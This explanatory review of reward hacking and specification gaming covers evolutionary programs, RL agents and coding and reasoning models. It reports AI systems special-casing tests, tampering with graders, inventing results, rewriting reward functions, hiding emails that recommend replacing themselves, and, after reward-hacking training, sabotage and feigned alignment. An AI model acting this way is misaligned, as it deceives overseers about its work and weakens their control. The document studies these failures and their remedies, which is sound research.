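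The most common kind of exploit, at 31 per cent, was skipping required steps and inventing their results. Another 24 per cent of exploits involved reading answers from files that were not part of the assignment, and 19 per cent involved tampering. The remaining 26 per cent involved special-casing, gaming the checks on output format, or disrupting the evaluation. When a run showed several kinds of exploit, its main label was the kind ranked highest on a fixed list, with tampering first and special-casing last, so counts based on main labels understate special-casing.

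Invented results fall between a loophole and tampering. In one run, the checker required a file of accuracy figures and a trained model file, but never loaded the model. The agent supplied made-up figures and an empty model file. The checker worked as written, which suggests a loophole. But the agent also falsified a measurement, which suggests tampering, as the AlphaEvolve program did when it reported a false length for its list.

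Thaman also created harder versions of the jobs, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent and R1-Zero's from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. None of the 13 models exploited the harder versions less often. Sonnet's increase alone could be chance, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be. Honest solutions took about twice as many steps on the harder versions, so the shortcuts saved more work.

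### What one developer saw during training

These benchmarks test finished models, whereas *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) examines one of the team's own models, Qwen-Turbo, on the tasks used to train it. The tasks came from bug fixes and other changes to real software projects, and the model earned reward when its final code passed the tests. Sixty per cent of runs passed.

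An automated review looked for seven behaviours that could let an agent pass the tests without ordinary debugging. The last column of the table is based on the distinction between loopholes and tampering and is not the Qwen Team's.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs with it that passed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | Loophole |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% | Answer lookup |
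| Adapting code to the expected grading | 8.8% | 56.4% | Usually a loophole |
| Changing the test software or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% | Tampering |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% | Answer lookup |
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | Answer lookup |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% | Tampering |

Special-casing appeared in 30 per cent of runs and tampering in at most 12 per cent. The tampering figure is lower if some runs included both kinds of tampering. This is the best evidence here that loopholes can be more common than tampering during a coding agent's training, although it comes from one model and relies on an automated reviewer.

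Runs with special-casing passed less often than average, perhaps because the final tests caught it or because the model resorted to it on tasks it would have failed anyway. Runs that retrieved the published solution were rarer but passed much more often.

It is hard to say whether a coding agent that looks up the published fix for a bug has exploited a loophole, because the user and the trainer want different things. The fix may be exactly the code the user wants, but the trainer wants the model to learn how to find and fix bugs, and copying a solution does not teach that.

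Thaman also summarizes reports on models from other developers. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic found that a model which learned to reward hack in coding tasks during training could then show deceptive and sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations. Certain changes to training reduced this effect.

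### Passing solutions that break the request

Solutions that satisfy the tests but not the request also affect published benchmark scores. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. The solutions came from Claude, GPT and Gemini models released in 2026 or shortly before.

For each one, an auditing agent listed the requirements in the written request and wrote new tests for any that the solution might have missed. A new test counted only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it. If the coding agent's solution failed, another agent checked whether the request required the tested behaviour.

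The audit rejected 1,545 solutions, or 34.4 per cent. This would reduce the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent.

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Rejected by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

In one DeepSWE task, software had to save compressed snapshots of its state, and a test checked that one snapshot was smaller than another. The agent's code cut off the end of the compressed data when it was too long. The result was small enough to pass but no longer a valid compressed file. An agent could exploit this loophole in the size check without memorizing any test input.

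In another task, the agent overlooked what would happen if a program assigned a list to a reordered version of itself, which looks like an ordinary mistake. Both solutions count towards the 34.4 per cent, so the figure measures how often incomplete tests accept bad code, not how often agents game them.

The exact figure also depends on how the auditor reads a vague request. A less intensive method reused each new test on every solution to the same task. On the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues tried it, it rejected 1,863 solutions, while the full audit rejected 1,265. The full audit agreed with only about half of the 1,863 rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to behaviour that the requests implied but did not clearly state.

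Most of GenProg's patches likewise failed when researchers checked them more closely. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier manual audit, SWE-Bench+, which excluded patches that had passed because of weak tests or leaked solutions. This lowered one language-model agent's success rate from 12.47 to 3.97 per cent.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

The audit by Yao and colleagues considered only solutions that passed the tests, so it could lower a success rate but never raise it. Some tests also reject correct code, which the audit would have missed.

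Among training tasks built automatically from software projects, the Qwen Team found several whose tests did not match the request. One request consisted of the words "do-while loop", but the tests also required two unrelated features. Another asked for code to delete a dataset, but the test required an exact message that contained a spelling mistake, so a model that did what was asked and spelled the message correctly would fail.

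Such errors can survive expert review. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks, selected after 93 professional developers screened a larger benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. It reported that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

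SWE-bench Verified also had the lowest share of wrongly accepted solutions in the audit by Yao and colleagues. A demanding test suite may catch more bad code but also reject more good code. However, the two audits used different methods, so comparing them cannot establish this trade-off.

Training on overly strict tests could push a model towards special-casing. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the dataset task. Seven delete the dataset correctly but fail the test, and the eighth copies the misspelled message from the test and passes. Group relative policy optimization gives the passing attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Training makes copying from the test more likely and the seven reasonable solutions less likely.

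If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens, for example, when the tests are hidden and no attempt produces the misspelled message by chance. An unfair test is therefore most harmful when the model can see the output required to pass it.

In the Qwen Team's data, tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be flawed than tasks it solved often, so many flawed tasks probably wasted training effort without rewarding any exploit. After the team filtered out tasks with unclear requests or mismatched tests, training produced better results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. The team did not report whether filtering also reduced special-casing of the tests.

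A few bad training examples may be enough to cause reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code*, in which cheating in only 1 per cent of a model's training examples led to severe reward hacking during later reinforcement learning. Those examples demonstrated cheating directly, so the result does not show that an unfair test would have the same effect. Strict tests plausibly lead to special-casing, but nobody in these studies measured that link directly.

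### Remedies and their measured effects

Researchers have tried changing the instructions, the environment, the reward and the agent's own review of its work.

| Change | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of ImpossibleBench tasks | 92% | 1% |
| A more secure environment | Average exploit rate on the Reward Hacking Benchmark | 6.5% | 0.8% |
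| A penalty for shortcuts during training | Qwen-Turbo runs that passed by a monitored shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Self-review after each improvement, graphics programs | Visible score improved but real score did not | 78.5% | 59.1% |
| Self-review after each improvement, algorithm problems | Visible score improved but real score did not | 44.1% | 64.8% |

The prompt had the largest effect. The drop from 92 to 1 per cent suggests that GPT-5 could follow the written request instead of the tests, and that much of its cheating depended on how the prompt described the job. But the result comes from one model on one set of impossible tasks. Changing the prompt also doesn't change the reward, so if training continues to reward every pass, a model may learn to ignore an instruction that lowers its pass rate.

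Thaman made the environment more secure by removing files that contained answers, protecting the grading software, checking intermediate steps and varying the expected outputs. The models completed about as many tasks as before. These measures mostly removed opportunities for tampering and for reading leaked answers, so the result is weaker evidence about special-casing.

The Qwen Team based its penalty on a monitor that examined how a model had reached its solution. The monitor focused on suspicious ways of finding information, such as opening the published fix, so the results are better evidence about answer lookup than about special-casing. On three benchmarks, the average share of runs that passed without a monitored shortcut rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. The ordinary pass rate, which also counts runs that used shortcuts, fell from 68.8 to 61.1 per cent, so a developer who looked only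 at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The same monitor shaped the training and measured its success, so shortcuts it missed would count as clean passes. The Qwen Team reduced this risk by regularly reviewing new runs and adding the exploits it found to the monitor. Self-review, in which the model checks its own changes for reward hacking, was much less reliable than the monitor and coincided with more hacking on the algorithm problems.

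Hidden tests address special-casing because an agent cannot write a lookup table for inputs it has never seen. But if a search program repeatedly keeps the version with the best hidden score, the hidden tests become part of the objective, and the search can overfit them too.

Hidden tests can also be incomplete. SWE-Marathon grades solutions with a hidden, multi-layer checker, yet Yao and colleagues rejected 15 of the 28 passing solutions they examined. If the size check for compressed snapshots had been hidden, the tests would still not have checked that the file could be opened.

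Thaman's results suggest that hiding the tests might also encourage exploits. Exploit rates rose sharply in jobs with at least five steps, and the fifth step was the first one graded on data the agent could not see. Thaman's explanation is that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent can no longer check its own work. Longer jobs are also harder in other ways, so the results do not show that hiding the tests caused the increase.

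Developers could also let agents report that a task is impossible or that its tests contradict the request. Without that option, an agent given a test that passes only if the code classifies 7 as not prime can only fail or game the test. But if a report earns zero reward during training, the same as a failure, and special-casing the test earns 1, training still favors special-casing.

Rewarding every report that a task is impossible would create a different loophole. If a report earned 0.3, an agent would do better to declare a task impossible whenever its chance of passing was below 30 per cent, even if the task was merely difficult. The same incentive made jumping into the pit the best way to end the maze. The reward would have to depend on whether the task really was impossible. A trainer could check this on tasks with deliberately contradictory tests, but would often need a person to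 judge real ones.

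## What search power and prior knowledge change

Whether an optimizer uses a loophole depends on what it can produce, how thoroughly it searches and what it has learned before the search begins. Codex, for example, passed nearly all the visible tests for its compiler with a lookup table, a kind of program that GenProg could hardly have written.

### Stronger agents with the same flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept flawed rewards fixed and varied the strength of the agents. Their reinforcement learning agents drove cars in simulated traffic, set COVID-19 restrictions for a simulated city, gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. Each environment had a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, for a total of nine. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights,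 some left out a consideration or replaced it with a related quantity, and one measured only part of the road. The agents learned from a proxy, and the researchers then scored them on the true reward.

Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They varied the agent's neural network size, training time, action precision and observation quality. They mainly varied network size, increasing it by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at a particular network size, when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

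One of these abrupt shifts happened where a slip road joins a motorway. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving, and the agent controlled a few that had to merge. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars and slowed the others slightly, while agents with large networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. The motorway traffic then flowed freely, and the average speed rose because far more cars were on the motorway than on the slip road.

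The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 19 motorway cars and one merging car on a 2,400-metre road. The stranded car's journey counts as 1,000 seconds.

| | The car merges | The car stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 19 motorway cars | 20 m/s | 24 m/s |
| Speed of the merging car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (the proxy) | 20 m/s | 22.8 m/s |
| Average journey (the goal) | 120 s | 145 s |

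This is a clean loophole, since the simulator measures speed correctly and works as designed. The reason only large networks found it is less obvious, because stopping a car takes little skill. Pan and colleagues document the switch but do not establish its cause. A developer who had tested only small networks would have had no warning of the switch.

Three of the five failures come from the traffic simulator. Whether the other two are failures depends more on whose goal counts. In the COVID-19 environment, the proxy left out political backlash against restrictions. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, but the public may resent strict rules when few people are visibly ill. In the diabetes environment, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger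 networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk. Many doctors would prefer them, even though the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, at $1,350 each.

More power did no harm with the other four proxies, and sometimes it helped. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation ran on. Fixing the bug would have ended that trick, but the car would still have been stuck on the slip road.

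The result can also depend on how one measures search power. With a Riverraid proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, using larger networks did not lower the true reward, but training for longer did, after an initial period in which the proxy and true rewards rose together.

A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not prevent the true reward from declining as agents got stronger. Pan and colleagues found such a correlation in most of their environments, measured over 30 runs of an agent from early in training and 30 runs of a trained one. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50.

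In later results, capability affects how much models exploit loopholes, but the direction of the effect varies. Stronger language models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench but had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results on SpecBench. Marklund and colleagues list limiting optimization power as one proposed remedy for a misspecified objective. Such limits would have kept the traffic moving but also produced worse pilots in Riverraid.

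### An agent that hallucinated its goal

In the dungeon game NetHack, more skilled agents found a loophole that weaker agents had missed. In one benchmark task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down, and standing next to her. An untrained agent almost never gets that far, so it learns almost nothing from the reward alone.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward based on a language model's knowledge of the game. It took three steps:

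1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion weights, compared pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens.", and picked the one that suggested better play.
2. A reward model learned to predict these choices from about 500,000 pairs.
3. A reinforcement learning agent trained on the sum of this reward and the reward for finding the Oracle.

To prevent reward cycles, the researchers divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, so a second appearance earned an eighth as much as the first. Since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … stays below 1.21, no message could earn much more in total than its first reward. When they removed this division, the agent got stuck endlessly trying to interact with objects that its controls did not let it use.

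The trained agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of episodes, on a task where nobody had reported meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story, give 40 per cent. But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made other monsters appear on its screen as random creatures. Then it approached a monster without attacking it and tried to stay alive. If the monster happened to look like the Oracle, the benchmark counted the task as complete.

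By the documentation test this is a loophole. Hallucination is an ordinary part of NetHack, and the benchmark correctly detected that a neighbouring character looked like the Oracle. Its designers had not required the character to be the Oracle. The agent did alter the display that the check relied on, which is a case for calling this tampering, but it did so by a normal move in the game and left the checking process unchanged. Klissarov and colleagues later added the condition that success counts only when the agent is not hallucinating. Their method still found the real Oracle in some episodes, though less often.

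Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that the added reward had made the search more powerful. Other results in the paper support this suspicion. An agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences stayed alive longer and killed more monsters than one trained on the game's score, and the exploit requires both skills. When smaller versions of Llama 2 supplied the preferences, the agents reached the Oracle, real or imagined, much less consistently.

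Search power alone does not determine whether an agent exploits a loophole. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt that asked Llama 2 for its preferences, keeping nearly the same meaning. An agent trained with the new preferences went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Both agents had the same loophole available and a judge of the same size, so a small difference in the added reward decided which of two difficult routes the search took.

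Klissarov and colleagues call the failure "misalignment by composition" because each reward led to acceptable behaviour when an agent trained on it alone. That name seems to slightly understate the flaw in the Oracle reward, which contained the loophole from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably because it was too weak to find the Oracle by any route.

Llama 2 also had no opportunity to reject the loophole. It had considerable knowledge of NetHack, but it only compared pairs of messages and was never prompted to assess whether a hallucinated Oracle should count as success.

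### When knowledge steers the search away

With the same method, prior knowledge also discouraged an exploit. A NetHack player starts with a pet that helps in fights. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the player to score from. Agents trained on the game's score killed their pet 99.4 per cent of the time. Llama 2 had ranked messages about hurting a kitten among the worst, and agents trained on its preferences killed their pet about 33 per cent of the time, though this varied widely between training runs. They still reached a higher score than the agents trained on the score itself.

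In the building game Minecraft, the outcome of reinforcement learning depended on which human play a model had first learned from. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained a model to imitate people playing in online videos. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers first collected a small set of games that did, and used it to train a second network to infer the keys from changes on the screen. After the imitation training, they trained the model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining items. Each item helps the player make the next, from wood to a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and then better tools.

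Dharna and colleagues describe how the model got stuck at the start of this chain. A player who clicks on a recipe and closes the inventory at the right moment sees the item appear without having made it. This phantom item is unusable, but the reward function counted it. The model learned to collect phantom crafting tables, and without a real table it could not make a pickaxe. A second model, specialized in the first few minutes of play, did not do this. The researchers attribute the difference to its stronger habit of gathering wood and making the table properly.

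Phantom crafting exploits a bug, because the item would not have appeared if the inventory screen had worked properly. It is still useful evidence about the search, because the exploit was available to both models and only one adopted it.

The phantom table also differs from the hallucinated Oracle in how much reward it yields. Suppose each of five items in the chain earns 1 point. A phantom table and a real table each earn 1 point, but only the real one lets the agent make the other four items and earn all 5 points. An unskilled agent that never gets beyond the table earns 1 point either way, and the phantom takes less work. Once an agent can make the later items, it earns more with the real table. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that a model which often reaches the later items will drop the shortcut even if it rediscovers it.

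Extra skill therefore helps when the exploit scores worse than good work, as it did here and probably with the agents that died on purpose in Road Runner. It doesn't help in CoastRunners, where circling the lagoon scored higher than finishing the race normally. In the Oracle task, the exploit earned the same 50 points as the intended route and skipped most of the dungeon. This difference between tasks explains much of the disagreement over whether stronger systems exploit their objectives more.

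### How a language model arrives at an exploit

Language models start with far more knowledge than the Minecraft model, and they can arrive at an exploit in several ways. Training may have already rewarded the exploit. The model may find it during a task, by seeing its score and trying again. Or it may work the exploit out from the task description before it has received any score.

Revising against a score can be surprisingly effective. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested four OpenAI models without changing their weights. After each attempt at a task, the model saw its reward. If the reward was too low, the researchers prompted it to reflect on how to do better, and it tried again with its earlier attempts still in context. In the main task, the model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete.

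The smallest model, GPT-4o mini, never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts. It did so in 2 per cent of sequences of attempts with reflection. The other models' rates rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent, and the more capable models needed fewer rounds.

Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the result for GPT-4o mini. If a model fails in 10,000 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a sequence of ten independent attempts would include a success about 0.3 per cent of the time, well below 2 per cent. The feedback must have directed the search, much as selection directs an evolutionary algorithm.

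The task is weaker evidence about loopholes than these figures suggest. Editing the checklist falsifies the record that the score depends on, so it is closer to tampering than to exploiting a loophole. No honest answer could earn the reward, so each request to improve pushed the model towards editing the checklist, the only way to earn it. In some transcripts the model seems to have misunderstood and tried to finish the work, although it was too late according to the prompt.

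McKee-Reid and colleagues also showed how an exploit found at run time can end up in a model's weights. In a small experiment, they trained GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts, task by task. In two of three such runs, the model then rewrote its own reward function, though rarely, in a later task it had not trained on. This never happened when the training examples came from single attempts.

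### Eight settings for reasoning models

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) is the broadest study of the question. It introduces eight settings in which a model can score well through behaviour that its developers or users would not want.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Offering the feedback link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones |
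| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score best |
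| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking an undesirable action that the prompt says will earn a high reward |

Two of the settings include a comparison to rule out innocent explanations. A model might leave out the feedback link at random, so only the difference in how often it does this between the two kinds of customer counts. The email assistant also sees messages that recommend replacing the user's Slack assistant, and its score is how much more often it hides messages that recommend replacing the email assistant itself.

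The programming and customer-service settings contain loopholes in the sense used so far. An invented answer or a false sale also corrupts a record, so it falls between exploiting a loophole and tampering. The multiple-choice settings are the weakest evidence, because their prompts state a bad scoring rule, which a model could take as an instruction.

Every leading model the researchers tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. All three date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

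In the data-entry setting, a model worked out an exploit before it had received any score for the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to summarize an article, but the file was empty. It read the scoring program's code and found that the program checked only that each answer existed and had the right format. It then made up a summary.

To measure the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the researchers compared four pairs of publicly available models from before and after this training, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In every pair, the later model gamed the settings more often, with a relative increase of between 32 and 170 per cent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

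Averaged across the pairs, the rate rose in every setting but one. It roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 per cent in the others. Much of the training was on mathematics and code, and the models may have learned exploits there and carried them over, which would explain this pattern. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cases tests partly because its training rewarded doing so.

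Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also point out that reasoning training may teach a general style of problem-solving that leads to exploits even if none occurred in training. They had no access to the leading models' training records, so they could not distinguish between the two explanations. Some earlier models also made so little progress on data entry that they never reached the point where they could cheat, so part of the increase in cheating on that task may come from greater competence.

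Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed more at the high reasoning level than at the low one, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Longer reasoning reduced each model's gaming in at least one setting. In the sales setting, the two Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. With no reasoning, the Claude models gamed at least as often as at any other reasoning level.

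These results suggest that reasoning is more than additional search. Extra reasoning gives a model more chances to find an exploit, but also more chances to notice that nobody would want it. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Knowing what the user wants

Evolution has no representation of the designer's purpose, and neither does a reinforcement learning agent that starts from random weights. A language model, however, can often state the purpose and recognize that its own solution doesn't achieve it.

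METR reported direct evidence of this in June 2025. After OpenAI's o3 gamed tasks in METR's evaluations, METR asked it whether the behaviour matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no all ten times. Some of the behaviour did not involve loopholes. For example, when asked to speed up a program, o3 once wrote code that fetched the answer the scoring software had already computed.

A model's answers after a task are limited evidence of what happened during it, because the question suggests that something was wrong and the model might recognize the problem only when asked. Text the model writes during the task is more informative. In one transcript from McKee-Reid and colleagues, GPT-4o mini planned to change its reward function to "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". However, the model had already trained on other specification-gaming tasks, and many of its transcripts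 were less coherent.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that, after reasoning training, models more often mentioned opportunities to exploit the scoring, for instance by noting that an answer could still score well even though the task was missing. They could not tell whether the models were considering these opportunities more or only writing them down more often. Very rarely, some models also remarked that they might be in a test. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

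Models' knowledge of the user's wishes does affect gaming when the instructions appeal to it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. Gaming fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had started at a low rate. It dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming ones. The effect is probably smaller in real use, because designers who need such an instruction usually can't name every exploit in advance.

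They also gave models an honest alternative to gaming the three impossible tasks (the two programming settings and data entry). Models could skip the data entry task with the missing description or give up on the programming problem. In data entry, this reduced gaming to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model. It worked less well in programming. Overall, OpenAI's models and Grok 4 improved a great deal, while the rest stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

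None of these instructions changed a scoring rule. The data-entry program would still have accepted an invented summary, so a model that declined to write one gave up points that another model could collect. Prior knowledge closes a loophole only if someone uses that knowledge to rewrite the objective, as Klissarov and colleagues did when they excluded hallucinated Oracles. Otherwise, the knowledge lets the model, or a monitor that reads the model's work, recognize the loophole, and the outcome depends on whether either one acts.

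Training that rewards every pass can weaken that restraint, even when the model could explain what is wrong with the exploit. In work published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers studied what else a model learns from such training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments they knew were exploitable. One exploit tampered with the test program by making it stop early and report success.

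The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing tests. It sometimes sabotaged code meant for safety research and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about different ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that rewarding a model for exploits can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic's researchers then left the exploitable tests unchanged but told the model during training that exploiting them was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Their explanation is that a model which cheats against instructions comes to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission breaks this association.

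## The argument that any optimizer will find such loopholes

GenProg kept a program that returned empty lists because that program passed the tests, and coding agents keep lookup tables for the same reason. If this has nothing to do with how either system works, then optimizers that nobody has invented yet should exploit loopholes too. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Objectives for complex goals usually leave something out.
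2. An incomplete objective often gives high scores to solutions that nobody wanted.
3. A search guided only by the score has no reason to avoid those solutions.
4. Those solutions are often easier to reach than the intended one.
5. None of this depends on how the optimizer produces its next candidates.

The conclusion is that loopholes will keep appearing in new kinds of optimizer, including any that do not use deep learning (training large neural networks). The claim about optimizers without deep learning is the best supported, because GenProg already exploited loopholes without a neural network. Lehman and colleagues point out that something similar happens outside computers in directed evolution, where biologists breed proteins or nucleic acids in the laboratory. Selecting for exactly the right property is often slow, so biologists use a faster test, and the molecules that pass it often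 differ from what they wanted.

### How often an omission matters

A score can fully capture some goals. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one chosen input signal. One set contained so few rules that the experimenters suspected an exploit, so they tested it on every possible case, which would have revealed any error. It was right every time, because it cleverly used the order in which the software evaluated its rules.

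Most practical tasks have no such list of cases. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. Its owner also wants it not to break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into people. Listing such conditions takes a lot of work, and the list is still likely to miss some. The first premise is therefore sound for work in open surroundings and much weaker for board games and parts of mathematics.

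However, an omission does not always do harm. In the 1990s Peter Bentley evolved designs for tables, scoring them on criteria such as having a flat top, staying upright under a load and being light enough to carry. Criteria like these don't include legroom. The search still produced several good tables, and one that Bentley's project built stayed in use for nearly two decades.

Mathematics alone cannot justify the word "often" in the second premise. Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable in theory, but when Karwowski and colleagues optimized random proxies, the true return rose and then fell in only about a fifth of their experiments. The high failure rates in program repair are better evidence, though they come from one kind of task.

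### Whether the update method matters

The third premise is close to true by definition. A search guided only by the score cannot distinguish a bad solution from a good one with the same score. Leike and colleagues expected their agents to fail because the algorithms had no mechanism for optimizing anything except the visible reward. It is unclear, however, how many optimizers use only the score.

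CycleGAN, an image-translation system, gives some support to the fifth premise because it belongs to none of the three families. Its networks learn by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce a measured error. Dharna and colleagues describe how Casey Chu and his co-workers trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The map had to look like a real map, and the photograph rebuilt from it had to match the original. A map contains far too little visible detail for that, so CycleGAN learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern. Black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly in the rebuilt photograph, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

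The comparison with the original photograph was accurate, but it did not require the information to be visible in the map. I think this is better described as a loophole than as a fooled judge, because although a second network checked whether the maps looked real, they looked right to people too.

The update method itself can still produce unwanted results. In genetic programming, evolved programs tend to fill up with junk code that does nothing. Lehman and colleagues explain that most random changes damage a program, and junk protects it by making those changes less likely to hit code that matters. For example, if a program has 20 lines that matter and 180 lines of junk, nine out of ten random line changes fall in the junk and do no harm. The junk doesn't raise the program's own score, but it makes the program's offspring more likely to survive.

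The padded program scores no better, so the padding is not a loophole. But it means that a strange result in one family of optimizers may come from how that family makes its copies, and if so, there is no reason to expect the same result in other families.

### A boat race on eight squares

Researchers can rarely tell whether a loophole is easier to reach than the intended solution, because they usually cannot count the solutions of each kind. The boat race that Leike and colleagues designed is small enough for researchers to count both kinds.

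The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall. The board printed in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which gives the game to language models, shows four plain corners alternating with four tiles marked by clockwise arrows. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile while moving clockwise. A score hidden from the agent measures progress around the track. The loophole is to step onto an arrow tile, step back and repeat.

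An agent that starts in a corner and goes round the track earns +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. An agent that steps back and forth earns the same sequence, so the reward favours neither behaviour at any discount factor.

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms on this task: A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow, which learns to estimate the value of each action. Both moved back and forth instead of completing the race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that PPO, a third algorithm, also finds the exploit when trained on the visible reward. Because that study started from well-behaved agents, it had to train them on the hidden score.

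Counting the possible policies suggests why all three went the same way. In every cell, one of the four moves leads clockwise, one leads anticlockwise and two run into a wall. An agent that always makes the same move in a given cell has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible policies. Of these, 4,370 earn the highest possible reward. Only one of them goes round the track, and the other 4,369 end up stepping back and forth.

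If an evolutionary algorithm began with 100 random policies of this kind, about seven would find a top-scoring exploit and almost certainly none would complete a lap. A lap scores no higher than these exploits, so selection would not favour a policy that completed one if it appeared later.

Language models do not start from random policies. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the boat race to four models released in 2025, without training them on it. The prompt showed the board and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards. In a 50-step episode, moving back and forth perfectly would earn a visible reward of 25 and a hidden score of 0.

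| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned nearly the maximum reward without being told to race. GPT-5-mini entered the loop. In the episode Çağatan and Zhao reproduce, it began stepping back and forth between two cells after step 36 and continued after its reasoning text described the oscillation.

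Çağatan and Zhao also describe how Qwen3-235B-Instruct played when it wasn't told to complete laps as a clear exploit. But an exploit should raise the visible reward, and this model lost almost 20 points when it could have gained 25. Telling it to complete laps raised both scores, so it seems more likely that it was playing badly. Even GPT-5-mini earned well under half of what a perfect exploit would have.

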